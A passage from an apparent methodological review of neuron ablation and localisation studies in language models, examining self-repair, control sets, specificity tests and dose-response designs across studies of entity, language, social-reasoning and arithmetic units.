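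To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure each head's ablation effect in the intact model and again after removing the three main heads, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score computed on the intact model alone. They also prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model as a component that does nothing. An anomaly score is also computed from the intact model, so it can't find such a backup either.

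Compensation can occur without a backup taking over. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes an early component that adds $x$ to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Ablating the first also stops the second from subtracting, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. This looks like repair only if one expects a fall of $x$. The ablation correctly measures the first component's necessity, because the output depended on it by $0.3x$.

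Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general works like this. They varied the dose given to one or two important MLP neurons and measured how much each later unit $r$ contributed to the correct answer. If the later units were switching on in an emergency, their contributions should stay flat and then jump. For 68 of 81 units they instead found a reliable slope, roughly following

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

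The slope $\gamma_r$ was negative for 52 of the 68 units, so these units supported the answer more as the signal from the important neurons weakened. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 for the four models.

This explanation is compatible with much of what Gong and colleagues observed. A unit with $\text{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -0.5$ contributes nothing in the intact model, where the dose is 1, and 0.5 when the dose is 0. A researcher who compared only those two states would call it a dormant backup. The two explanations differ on whether the unit responds gradually or like a switch, but under either one, ablating the first neuron alone understates what the model can lose. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the line. Their other evidence comes from a single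 task with a one-word answer.

Compensation may also be part of how some models normally work. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, with an average cosine of about −0.2. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. But GPT-2 didn't show this pattern, so it can't explain GPT-2's backup heads.

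A small effect from ablating one neuron is therefore weak evidence that the neuron is unimportant. Researchers can look for compensation by ablating the neuron together with suspected backups, or by holding the later components at their original values. Gong and colleagues used the second method to check their result. Performance on the task dropped sharply when they froze the selected heads after removing the main ones.

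### A worked case: neurons for people and places

Yona and colleagues used an anomaly score to choose neurons for causal tests in Qwen2.5-7B. For each of the 200 people, places and other entities, they selected the neuron with the highest stability score. They then tested whether recall of facts about the entity depends on that neuron, and whether the neuron can make the model recall those facts when the name is missing.

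For the first question, they multiplied the neuron's activation by a factor $\alpha$ at every token and lowered $\alpha$ from 1 to −3 in 20 steps. The top neuron for Barack Obama is number 10941 in layer 2 (counting from 0). At $\alpha = -3$, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Across all entities, 131 of the 200 neurons passed, meaning the intervention substantially reduced recall of the matching entity without breaking the model.

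Yona and colleagues call this necessity, but a factor of −3 does more than remove the neuron. It changes the activation by four times as much as zeroing would and reverses the direction of the neuron's output. That could suppress facts about Obama even if the model had other ways of recognising him. The large negative factor could be justified as a way to overcome self-repair, but the result would then show that the neuron can control recall, without showing that recall needs it. The number of neurons that cause the loss when zeroed could be well below 131. Since the 20 steps pass close to $\alpha = 0$, the researchers could report that number without further runs.

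For the second question, they replaced the name in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and intervened at that token. They first set the layer's activations to their average across entities, then moved the selected neuron from its average $m_j$ towards and beyond its value $v_j$ for the entity:

$$a_j = m_j + \alpha(v_j - m_j).$$

They counted a success if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens. They used only the 109 of the 262 questions that the model could answer by this standard when the name was present, to separate the effect of the intervention from gaps in the model's knowledge.

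| Activations at X | Success |
|---|---|
| Average entity only | 1.8% |
| Average entity plus another entity's neuron | 1.8% |
| Average entity plus the matching neuron | **63.3%** |

The difference is large, and the second control rules out the explanation that any strong disturbance would produce correct answers. One neuron worked nearly as well as several, succeeding for 41 of 79 entities compared with 42 for the larger set. But the starting point already includes the information that X is some entity, so the result shows that the neuron can turn an average entity into a particular one, not that it can produce the entity from nothing.

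For each entity, Yona and colleagues tried nine values of the strength $\alpha$ between 1 and 200 and reported the best result, which they acknowledge is optimistic. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the 63.3% success rate. If a wrong neuron succeeds 1.8% of the time, it would succeed at least once in nine independent attempts only about 15% of the time. The more serious problem is that only $\alpha = 1$ gives the neuron the activation it has when the name is present. A success that requires $\alpha = 200$ shows that an extreme activation can steer the model to the entity, but it does not show that the ordinary activation does.

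The insertion test also left out the 69 entities whose neurons had failed the first test. By a second criterion, based on the probability of the answer, 74 of the remaining 131 entities passed with a single neuron, which is 56% of those tested and 37% of the original 200.

### Names and last words

The entity prompts and the 399 generic prompts are both read at the last token, but only the entity prompts end in a name. A neuron that detects the word "Trump" would therefore score as highly as one that represents the person.

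The list of selected neurons contains some evidence that this happens. It includes four pairs of entities whose names end in the same word, and in three of those pairs both entities have the same top neuron.

| Entities | Same top neuron? | Passed negative scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, Empire of Japan | yes | both |
| Madrid, Atlético de Madrid | yes | both |
| Troy, Helen of Troy | yes | Troy only |
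| Mexico, New Mexico | no | New Mexico only |

A shared neuron is reasonable for Japan and the Empire of Japan, which are closely related, but less reasonable for a city and a football club, or a city and a woman. The neuron shared by Troy and Helen of Troy passed the causal test for Troy but failed it for Helen of Troy, as one would expect if it responds to the last word. Mexico and New Mexico show that the last word doesn't always determine which neuron is found.

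All 16 neurons selected in the first layer also failed the causal test, including those for "Doctor Who", "Back to the Future" and "It". These neurons have so little context from earlier words that they may respond mainly to the final token. If so, the causal test excluded some neurons that the baseline had failed to exclude.

Yona and colleagues address this concern by changing how a name is written. Most spellings and phrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same top neuron. "FBI" and its full form also shared a top neuron, as did versions of "Paris" in several languages and scripts. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that the neuron detects one particular token, because such a neuron would not respond to the same name in another alphabet.

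It covers only three well-known examples, however, and variants that still end in "Obama" don't test the effect of the last word. It also varies the wording while keeping the entity fixed. In the Troy and Madrid cases, the wording stays fixed while the entity varies, and the neuron followed the word. A neuron that represents "Madrid" in any spelling would fit both findings, but it would still be wrong to call it the neuron for Atlético de Madrid. More pairs like these and a baseline of other names in the same templates would help settle the question.

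### Weaker effects in other models

The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B kept the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 neurons passed the negative scaling test. Because that model started as a copy of the base model, this is stronger evidence that the neurons persist through further training than that they exist in other models. Far fewer neurons passed in four models from other families.

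| Model | Passed negative scaling | Also passed insertion | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | 37.5% |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 11.5% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |

Yona and colleagues counted an insertion as successful only if the answer reached at least 30% of its probability with the name present and clearly beat both controls. They could insert activations for up to five neurons and again chose the best strength for each entity. In OLMo, the strongest of the four models, negative scaling also reduced recall of the control entity. Across the four models, the top neuron stayed the same in only 30% to 50% of the tests with other spellings, acronyms and languages.

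Yona and colleagues suggest that the training data may explain the difference between families. Other models may also spread the recognition of a name over many neurons, and a method that selects one neuron at a time would miss this. Every entity had a top-scoring neuron in all of these models, so the ranking alone could not show that only one in forty would pass both tests in Llama and Mistral.

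## Control sets and specificity

A drop in performance after an ablation means little unless the researcher knows what ablating other neurons would do. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) selects 5,228 neurons, 1.1% of the model's total, that respond to parts of speech. Disabling them changed the grammatical category of the model's next word 41.2% of the time, compared with 3.6% when the same number of random neurons in each layer were disabled, so the number of neurons lost can't explain the result.

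A control can also show that an effect is not specific to the selected units. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) zeroes units that respond to syntax and compares the damage with that from zeroing five random selections of units. When the units were entries of the residual stream, zeroing them lowered accuracy, but zeroing random entries lowered it by almost exactly as much.

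### What each control excludes

A control set is a group of other neurons that receives the same intervention. Each kind excludes a different rival explanation of the damage.

| Control set | Rival explanation it excludes |
|---|---|
| Random neurons, same number | Losing that many neurons does this much damage, whichever they are |
| Random neurons, same number in each layer and module | The selected neurons are in a fragile part of the network |
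| Neurons with similar activations or weights | Removing large neurons does damage, whatever they respond to |
| Lowest-scoring neurons | The score is unrelated to the effect of ablation |
| Neurons localised for another behaviour | The method finds neurons that every behaviour needs |

Matching by layer and module takes little extra work. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) damages parts of a small Gemma model and looks for symptoms like those of stroke patients. Damage to selected attention weights in the early layers cut the model's responses to about a tenth of their usual length. Random damage of the same extent to the same kind of weights in the same layers did not change the length. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* matches its random sets by type of component. It defines necessity as the accuracy after ablating the control set minus the accuracy after ablating the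 selected set, divided by the intact model's accuracy.

Using the lowest-scoring neurons as a control can bias the comparison. If the ranking uses signed scores, the bottom includes neurons that become less active on the target prompts, which means they also respond to the concept. If it uses absolute raw differences, the bottom consists largely of neurons that are barely active, so zeroing them would do little damage. A better control uses neurons that score near zero but are as active as the selected ones.

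The last row of the table is the strictest test, because the control neurons have passed the same selection procedure. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) applies this idea to separate culture from language, which are easy to confuse because texts about a culture are often in its language. Neurons specific to a culture but not to a language accounted for about 76% of the damage from ablating all the culture neurons, so language can explain only part of the effect.

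### Why random sets are often too easy to beat

Suppose a model has 100,000 neurons, none of which responds to the concept. The activations of 1,000 large neurons have a standard deviation of 10, and those of the others have a standard deviation of 0.1. With a hundred prompts in each set, chance alone produces raw differences of about 1.4 for the large neurons and 0.014 for the small ones. The 500 neurons with the largest differences will all be large, while a random set of 500 will contain about five large neurons.

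If the damage from zeroing a neuron is proportional to its usual size, the selected set does

$$\frac{500 \times 10}{5 \times 10 + 495 \times 0.1} \approx 50$$

times as much damage as the random set. The researcher would have strong evidence for a set of neurons that has nothing to do with the concept. The other 500 large neurons would do as much damage as the selected ones, so a control matched on size would expose the mistake.

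Z-scores remove this advantage and can even reverse it, because they favour near-silent neurons, and removing these may do less damage than removing a random set. A localised set could then fail the comparison with random sets even if it matters more than other neurons with similarly small activations.

Hanna and colleagues raise a related objection to earlier claims to have found a "language network" in language models. Ablating the selected neurons did more damage than ablating random ones, but they argue that the method may simply have selected outlier neurons.

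### Two examples of matched controls

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for neurons that a model needs for everything, which they call keystone neurons. Their units include rows and columns of both the attention and MLP matrices. They gave each model four prompts, on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and arithmetic in Chinese, and kept the units with the largest average activations on all four. They then zeroed more and more of these units until the model collapsed, which took 90 of about 1.2 million units in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

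The researchers enlarged the set until the model failed, so evidence that these units are special has to come from the controls rather than from the failure itself. The table gives accuracy in percent after removing the same number of units in different ways.

| Units removed | Llama, knowledge | Llama, maths | Qwen2.5-7B, knowledge | Qwen2.5-7B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 49.6 | 75.7 | 74.8 |
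| Random | 70.6 | 48.6 | 74.5 | 68.8 |
| Largest weights | 67.6 | 29.5 | 45.2 | 10.8 |
| Keystone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Qwen, removing the units with the largest weights did far more damage than removing random ones. Researchers who compared their chosen neurons only with random sets could mistake an effect this large for evidence about a concept. Removing the keystone units still did much more damage than removing either control set.

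Ji and colleagues also confined the random units to one kind of matrix at a time. Removing them from Qwen's attention key matrices lowered maths accuracy to 62.8%, while removing them from the matrices that feed its MLP neurons left it at 76.4%. Location therefore affects accuracy, but far too little to explain a complete collapse. Replacing each keystone unit with a random unit from the same matrix also led to collapse, so the collapse did not depend on using zero as the replacement value.

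The units were selected for their large activations, but none of these controls matches them on activation size. Units with large weights don't necessarily have large activations. A closer control would use units that are as active on average as the selected ones but reach the top of the ranking on only one or two of the four prompts.

In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) matched their controls on activation. They studied small networks that solve physics equations, such as the heat equation, and tested features from a sparse autoencoder rather than neurons. For each physical quantity, they chose the feature that correlated with it most strongly, then picked the ten control features closest to it in mean activation and output-vector length. They removed each feature at four strengths and measured the share of the equation's domain in space and time that contained 80% of the resulting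 change. A smaller share means a more localised effect.

Although the idea is good, the details weaken the test. The training procedure gives every feature an output vector of length 1, so matching on length does nothing. The intervention also takes place just before the network's final, linear layer. If $z_k$ is the feature's activation, $d_k$ its output vector, $W$ the final matrix and $\alpha$ the strength of the removal, the change in output is exactly

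$$\Delta u = \alpha\, z_k\, (W d_k).$$

Only $z_k$ varies from place to place, so the effect has the same shape as the activation. Measuring how localised the effect is adds nothing to what the recorded activations already show. The response to the four strengths has to be a straight line for the same reason.

Patil and colleagues define their measure so that negative values favour the selected feature, but the average was positive for four of the six equations, and they present positive values as a success. Either the sign in the definition or the conclusion must be wrong.

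### The ablation test of calibrated concept profiles

Wilam's ablation test covered the 16 constructs for which Python's grammar fixes the next token at some positions. For each construct, it compared the loss at those positions after zeroing the construct's top 5% of neurons with the average loss after zeroing 200 random sets of the same size. The loss is in nats, and an increase of 0.40 nats means the probability of the correct token falls by about a third.

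| Training text read so far | Median extra loss | 95% interval | Constructs above the random average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.19 billion tokens | 0.06 | 0.02–0.14 | 12 of 16 |
| 83.9 billion | 0.25 | 0.03–0.66 | 14 of 16 |
| 2,034 billion | 0.40 | 0.10–0.70 | 14 of 16 |

If the selected neurons were no better than random ones and each construct had an even chance of exceeding the average, 14 or more of 16 would do so about 0.2% of the time. Some effects were very large. For `try`, which introduces code that may fail, intervening on the selected neurons raised the loss by 5.95 nats more than intervening on a random set, which makes the correct token about 380 times less probable than with the random set.

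Wilam concludes that the neurons acquired most of their function between the first two stages. The intervals for the last two stages overlap almost entirely, so a further increase is uncertain. Part of the trend could also arise because removing neurons can't make a prediction much worse if the model can't yet predict the token well.

Wilam avoids the natural step of dividing the extra loss by the standard deviation across random sets, because a few random sets happened to include neurons that the model depends on heavily, and the standard deviation kept growing as more sets were added. Suppose that 19 in 20 random sets raise the loss by about 0.1 and one in 20 raises it by 5. Ten random sets would miss the rare case 60% of the time, and their standard deviation would then be close to zero. With thousands of sets it would be about 1.07, so the same localised set could look extraordinary or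 unremarkable depending on which random sets were drawn.

Ranking the localised set among the random ones avoids this problem. In a separate comparison with 320 random sets, the selected neurons did more damage than every random set for 2 of the 16 constructs at the first stage and for 8 at each of the two later stages. Beating every random set is a demanding standard because each contains 5% of all neurons, so any neuron vital to the whole model will be in about 16 of the 320.

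The number of random sets limits how strong this evidence can be. The p-value follows the same formula as in the comparison with random networks, so with 320 sets it can't fall below 1/321, or about 0.003, however large the localised set's margin over the random sets. The Holm correction for testing 16 constructs multiplies the smallest p-value by 16, which gives at least 0.0498. With 319 sets the minimum would be exactly 0.05, so 320 is the smallest number that allows any construct to fall below the usual 0.05 threshold.

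These random sets match the selected neurons only in number, so differences in location or size could explain the effect. Size probably contributes, because the effect is larger for neurons chosen with a single pooled unit. The comparison also doesn't test whether the neurons for `for` matter more to loops than to other code. Many of them rank highly for other constructs too, so removing them could make the model worse at predicting Python in general.

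### Specificity as a two-by-two test

Testing specificity requires at least two localised sets and two tasks. Let $\Delta_A(S)$ be the drop in performance on task A after removing set $S$. The sets $S_A$ and $S_B$ are specific to their tasks if

$$\Delta_A(S_A) > \Delta_A(S_B) \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_B(S_B) > \Delta_B(S_A).$$

One set is not enough. If removing $S_A$ harms task A more than task B, task A may simply be easier to disrupt.

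Even with two sets, general damage can look specific. Suppose a model scores 90% on both tasks. Task A has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50% and accuracy can fall by only about 40 points. Task B has open-ended answers, so accuracy can fall by 90 points. Suppose also that neither set is specific to any task, but that removing $S_A$ does mild general damage and removing $S_B$ does severe general damage.

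| Set removed | Drop on task A | Drop on task B |
|---|---|---|
| $S_A$ | 30 points | 10 points |
| $S_B$ | 40 points | 80 points |

$S_B$ harms task A more than $S_A$ does, so the first inequality fails, even though each set harms its own task more than the other task, as specialised sets would. If both sets cause only general damage, and more damage never improves performance, the more destructive set will do at least as much harm to both tasks, so the two inequalities can't both hold. Researchers should therefore compare different sets on the same task, not the same set on different tasks.

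*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures a "specificity gap", which is the drop in performance on a task from ablating the task's own set, minus the average drop on that task from ablating the sets for five other tasks. For sets of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the average gap was only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on the selection method. Most of these sets had passed a necessity test against matched random sets, so a set can be necessary for a task without being specific to it. For sets of individual MLP neurons, the average gap was 29.4 or 26.8 points.

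Each task needs its own comparison, because an average across tasks can also mislead. In the invented example, the gaps are −10 for task A and +70 for task B, which average +30 even though there is no specialisation. The study plots the tasks separately. Among the neuron sets, the clear exception is name completion, where removing the task's own neurons left accuracy unchanged.

The choice of the second task also matters, because related behaviours may share neurons. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, overwriting the activations of neurons specific to Chinese alone raised the loss on Chinese Wikipedia text by only 0.01. Overwriting those of neurons specific to Chinese and Japanese together raised the loss by 1.24 on the Chinese text and by 0.92 on Japanese text. A test limited to neurons specific to Chinese alone would have missed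 most of the effect.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to 46 tasks in four domains, such as language and physical reasoning. The researchers remove each task's neurons and measure the effect on every other task, for 2,070 combinations in total. This lets them compare the damage to other tasks in the same domain with the damage to tasks in different domains. The intact models had similar average accuracy in each domain (81% to 85%), so no domain had much further to fall just because it started higher.

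### Dose–response curves and matched damage

General damage is especially hard to rule out when an ablation ruins the model. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) zeroed the 1% of weights that mattered most across English, Chinese and French. They measured how well the models' activations predicted the brain activity of people listening to a story. The correlation between predicted and recorded activity fell by about 60%. But the ablation also raised Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, far above the roughly 150,000 it would have if it guessed evenly among all its tokens.

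A model this badly damaged would probably predict brain activity poorly whichever weights the researchers had removed. Cui and colleagues' random control removed as many weights, but it wasn't designed to do as much damage. They acknowledge the problem and suggest two better tests.

A dose–response curve shows the effect of removing a set gradually, either by shrinking its activations in steps or by ablating a growing share of its neurons. If $S_A$ is specific, task A should begin to fail at doses that leave task B nearly intact, and the reverse should hold for $S_B$. If the damage is general, the same task will usually begin to fail first whichever set the researcher removes. A single large dose can't distinguish these cases, because both tasks may already have collapsed.

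In the other test, the researcher matches the overall damage by adjusting the doses until both sets raise the loss on ordinary text by the same amount, then compares the drops on each task. In the invented example, both sets would then harm task A equally and task B equally, so the apparent specialisation would disappear.

Ji and colleagues removed increasing numbers of random units from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which allows a rough comparison at similar overall damage. Removing the 90 keystone units raised perplexity on web text from 11.8 to 522 and reduced accuracy to zero on all four benchmarks. Removing about 72,000 random units raised perplexity to 447 and reduced accuracy to 18.6% on general knowledge, 2% on multilingual maths and zero on the other two. The models lost nearly the same abilities in both cases, so the keystone units are unusual because removing so few of them does so much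 damage, not because their removal harms particular abilities.

However, matching on perplexity alone can miss some general damage. In Qwen3-8B, removing the keystone units raised perplexity on web text only from 15.7 to 19.5, but accuracy fell to zero on every benchmark. Guessing would score about 25% on the four-option general-knowledge questions, so the model must usually have failed to give a usable answer. A researcher who matched sets by perplexity would also need to check how often the model still answers in the required format.

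## What causal tests of localised neurons have found

Researchers have ablated sets of neurons localised for language, grammar, social reasoning, arithmetic, refusal and hallucination. Removing these sets usually harmed the model more than removing random neurons did, which supports the fourth premise. Far fewer sets have passed a stricter control or proved specific to one ability, and studies of social reasoning have reached opposite conclusions.

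### A language network in language models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the language localiser from brain imaging to 18 language models. They gave each model 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words, then calculated a t statistic for every entry of the residual stream after each layer. They treated these entries, rather than MLP neurons, as the model's units. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 131,072 units, because each of its 32 layers outputs a vector of 4,096 entries. The researchers called the units with the highest positive t statistics the model's language network.

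In ten models, they set between 0.125% and 1% of the units to zero and measured performance on tests of grammar and language understanding. As a control, they zeroed the same number of units drawn at random from the rest of the model. Removing the top 0.125% had a large effect on performance (Cohen's $d$ of 0.8), while removing random units had a very small one (0.1). Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool" when the top 1% was removed, but still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when the same number of random units was removed.

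Chance can't explain the selection, because the units also preferred sentences in new materials and responded less to arithmetic and computer code than to natural language. It is less clear that the model needs them specifically for language. A model that can only repeat "fool" would also fail an arithmetic test, so the effect of removing 1% of units is weak evidence that they are specific to language.

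AlKhamissi told EPFL, the Swiss university where the lead author works, that probably fewer than 100 neurons, "about 1% of units", are extremely relevant to language. These two figures don't match, because GPT2-XL has 76,800 units of this kind, so 1% is 768 and 0.125% is 96. Still, the results suggest that disabling a small number of units causes most of the damage. This could be because the model has a compact language network, or because a few units are necessary for everything it does.

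### Whether outliers explain the damage

Hanna and colleagues favour the second explanation. Some outlier units have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and models are so sensitive to them that storing their values less precisely can ruin performance. If the localiser selected such units, zeroing them would severely impair the model even if they had nothing to do with language.

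Hanna and colleagues expect outliers to rank highly because large activations tend to produce large differences. This is true of raw differences, but AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by $t$, which stays the same if all of a unit's activations become 20 times larger. An outlier gets a high $t$ only if its activations differ consistently between sentences and non-words. They could differ for reasons unrelated to meaning. For example, non-words tend to split into more tokens than familiar words, so twelve non-words may make a longer prompt than a twelve-word sentence.

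The study's choice of unit adds to the problem because it counts an extreme entry of the residual stream as a separate unit after each layer, even though such an entry usually persists through many layers. In the Llama model, five such entries could in principle fill 160 of the 164 places in the top 0.125%.

Mean ablation would be a good test of the outlier explanation, because setting massive activations to their means barely affected LLaMA2-7B's performance, while setting them to zero destroyed it. If setting the language units to their means did equally little harm, the outlier explanation would be very plausible.

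AlKhamissi and colleagues don't appear to have replied directly. The closest thing to a reply is in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, which shares an author, Greta Tuckute, with the language-network study. The paper tests 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. For each phenomenon, it zeroes the selected residual-stream units and measures how often the model still gives the grammatical sentence in a new pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

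The study includes two checks relevant to outliers. In the first, the researchers randomly labelled half of the grammatical sentences "ungrammatical" and repeated the selection on separate halves of the data. The selected sets overlapped by only 1.03%, about as much as two random sets would. They argue that outliers would have appeared in both sets. But when labels are random, $t$ has roughly the same distribution for every unit, however large its activations. The check shows that large activations alone don't get a unit selected, but the sets selected with the real labels could still contain outliers.

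In the second check, mean ablation also did more damage than removing random units. This is not strong evidence, because the two ablation methods were nearly the same operation in five of the seven models.

The damage also depends on how many units the researchers remove. These are average drops in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Share of units zeroed | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
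| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 |

Ablating a random 5% of units does nearly as much damage as ablating the selected 5%. Outliers could explain some of this. If an extreme entry persists through 30 layers, a random 1% of units has a 26% chance of including at least one of its 30 copies, and a random 5% has a 79% chance.

The effect at 1% also varied widely between models. Zeroing the selected units lowered accuracy by 20.91 points in Gemma and 12.72 in Mistral, but by only 0.76 in DeepSeek, where the effects were inconsistent. For each phenomenon, sets selected on separate halves of the data shared between 63% and 95% of their units, but the study found no significant relationship between this consistency and the damage from ablation. A set can therefore satisfy the third premise without satisfying the fourth.

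The study infers its main conclusion, that different types of grammatical agreement share units, from overlap between sets of units, not from ablation. Units for one type of agreement overlapped by 15% to 23% with units for other types, compared with 6% to 8% for grammar that doesn't involve agreement. But the agreement units also overlapped by 13% with units that respond to an unexpected noun or verb in a grammatical sentence, so some agreement units may respond to any odd sentence. Ablating the units for one type of agreement and testing the others would show whether the model depends on the shared units.

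### Theory of mind and arithmetic

Results are weaker for abilities other than language. AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units that support difficult reasoning and theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. Ablating the selected units did more damage than ablating random ones in only three of the ten models for reasoning and four for theory of mind.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, followed up these results in 11 language models and five models that also accept images. To find units for theory of mind, they compared ten stories about a person's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph. Both kinds of story involve information that is no longer true, but only the first requires reasoning about a mind. To find units for mathematics, they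 compared 100 sums using numbers between 100 and 200 with 100 using numbers up to 20. They averaged each residual-stream entry over all tokens and zeroed the 1% of units with the highest t statistics.

Removing these units did not lower performance significantly more than removing random ones on any of six benchmarks. Removing units from the mathematics contrast also lowered performance on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks more than removing units from the theory-of-mind contrast did, which is the opposite of what specificity requires.

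On MATH, a collection of competition-style problems, ablating the 1% of units with the lowest $t$ statistics reduced performance significantly more than ablating the top units or random ones. Jamaa and colleagues ranked units by signed $t$, so the bottom units are those that respond more to easy sums than to hard ones, and they could well matter for mathematics. The paper instead treats them as the units least involved in the task, and so finds the result surprising. Comparing the top units with random ones avoids this problem, but ablating the top units did not reduce performance significantly more in that comparison either.

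Small samples may explain the failure for theory of mind. With ten stories of each kind, a unit with a true $d$ of 0.5 has an expected $t$ of only about 1.1, while 1% of units that don't respond at all would exceed about 2.6 by chance. Many of the selected units could therefore be false positives. Small samples don't explain the failure for mathematics, where there are 100 sums of each kind and a unit with the same $d$ has an expected $t$ of 3.5. The contrast is a likelier explanation there, because it separates large numbers from small ones, while the benchmark also covers algebra, geometry and probability.

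Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, reached a more positive conclusion using 20 models and 1,400 new stimuli. Their contrasts covered beliefs, communication, economic games and moral judgement. In the games contrast, the target and baseline prompts contain the same story and differ only in the final question, which is about either what a player believes or how much money a player will receive. Using the same story controls for far more than a comparison between people and photographs does.

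They read activations at the last token before the answer and kept only significant units, up to 1% of the total. The control set contained the same number of units, with $t$ close to zero. Across all models and contrasts, zeroing the selected units lowered performance on theory of mind and on pragmatics (understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words). Both drops were larger than with the control set.

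However, the advantage over the control was small. On the scale of the statistical model, theory-of-mind performance fell by 0.25, with an excess over the control of 0.06. Pragmatics performance fell by 0.30, with an excess of 0.07. If these estimates are directly comparable, the control units did about three quarters as much damage as the selected ones.

The evidence for specificity is also weak. Tsvilodub and colleagues predicted that the ablation would harm pragmatics more than general language ability, but the 95% interval for the estimated difference included zero (0.17, from −0.07 to 0.41). Tests on selected models suggested that removing the units also harmed entity tracking, the ability to keep track of where objects are in a story, by a similar amount. The units may therefore help a model follow any story, including those about people's beliefs.

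The results also varied with the contrast. Only units from the beliefs and games contrasts did more damage than the control. Units from the communication contrast did not, although that contrast seems closest to pragmatics.

The two theory-of-mind studies are compatible if the first simply used too few stories, as its researchers suspected. But Tsvilodub and colleagues changed several other things as well:

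- They read activations at one token instead of averaging over the prompt.
- They ranked units by absolute $t$, so they included units that were less active on the target prompts.
- They compared the probabilities of the possible answers, while Jamaa and colleagues required the model to write the letter of the correct one. A damaged model could still favour the right answer but fail to write a letter.
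- They tested each model only on benchmarks where it performed above chance.

Any of these could have contributed to the difference. The third would be easy to check by scoring the same ablated models both ways.

### Selecting neurons by their estimated effect

Hanna and colleagues propose using circuits, selected by estimated effect, instead of activation differences. They studied five models on ten tasks. Five of the tasks concern the form of language, such as matching a verb to its subject, and the other five require knowledge or reasoning. For each task, they ranked the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks by integrated gradients. They then kept the smallest set that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance when every other connection carried values from a different prompt.

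The median overlap between circuits for the five language tasks was only 0.15 (a Jaccard index), compared with 0.11 between a language task and a reasoning task. If models had a single language network, the circuits for language tasks should largely coincide. But these circuits performed other language tasks better than reasoning tasks, so some mechanisms may be shared. The study treats each MLP block as a single component, so it can't show whether two tasks use the same neurons within a block.

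Han and colleagues tested neurons within the blocks and found a much clearer division. For each of their 46 tasks, they used attribution patching to select the top 0.1% of MLP neurons in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They replaced these neurons' activations with values from a version of the prompt that has a different answer, and measured accuracy on all the other tasks. The table shows the average drop in accuracy in percentage points.

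| Source of the neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All pairs of tasks | 25.9 | 2.5 |

Outliers can't easily explain this pattern, because removing neurons that the whole model needs would harm every domain. The table also leaves out the task used to select the neurons, so the effects it shows carry over to other tasks. Han and colleagues report similar results with mean and zero ablation.

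The effect varies more across domains than the overall figure of 25.9 suggests. The average of the four domains is only 19.1, so formal reasoning must account for a large share of the pairs. That domain includes arithmetic problems that differ only in format, which can be expected to share neurons. The effect is smallest for social reasoning, which fits the mixed results for theory of mind.

Shared vocabulary within a domain is another possible explanation, since social tasks all mention people and feelings. To test this, Han and colleagues repeated the overlap analysis in GPT-2, which represents such words but can't solve the reasoning tasks. The analysis separated language from reasoning but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. This suggests that the finer divisions depend on a model being able to do the tasks, although GPT-2 also differs from the other models in size and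 training.

The experiment doesn't show whether ranking these neurons by activation difference alone would have worked as well. Testing this requires changing the score while keeping the model, units and intervention the same.

### Stable rankings and causal effects

*Faithfulness to Refusal* does this for rows of the weight matrices, comparing seven ways of ranking them. It measures each method's stability as the correlation between its rankings from 8 and from 128 text samples. The table shows this stability and the damage from zeroing the lowest-ranked 30% of rows for four of the methods in LLaMA-3.1-8B.

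| Ranking method | Stability | Perplexity after removing the lowest 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Weights combined with activations (Wanda) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Average absolute activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 |

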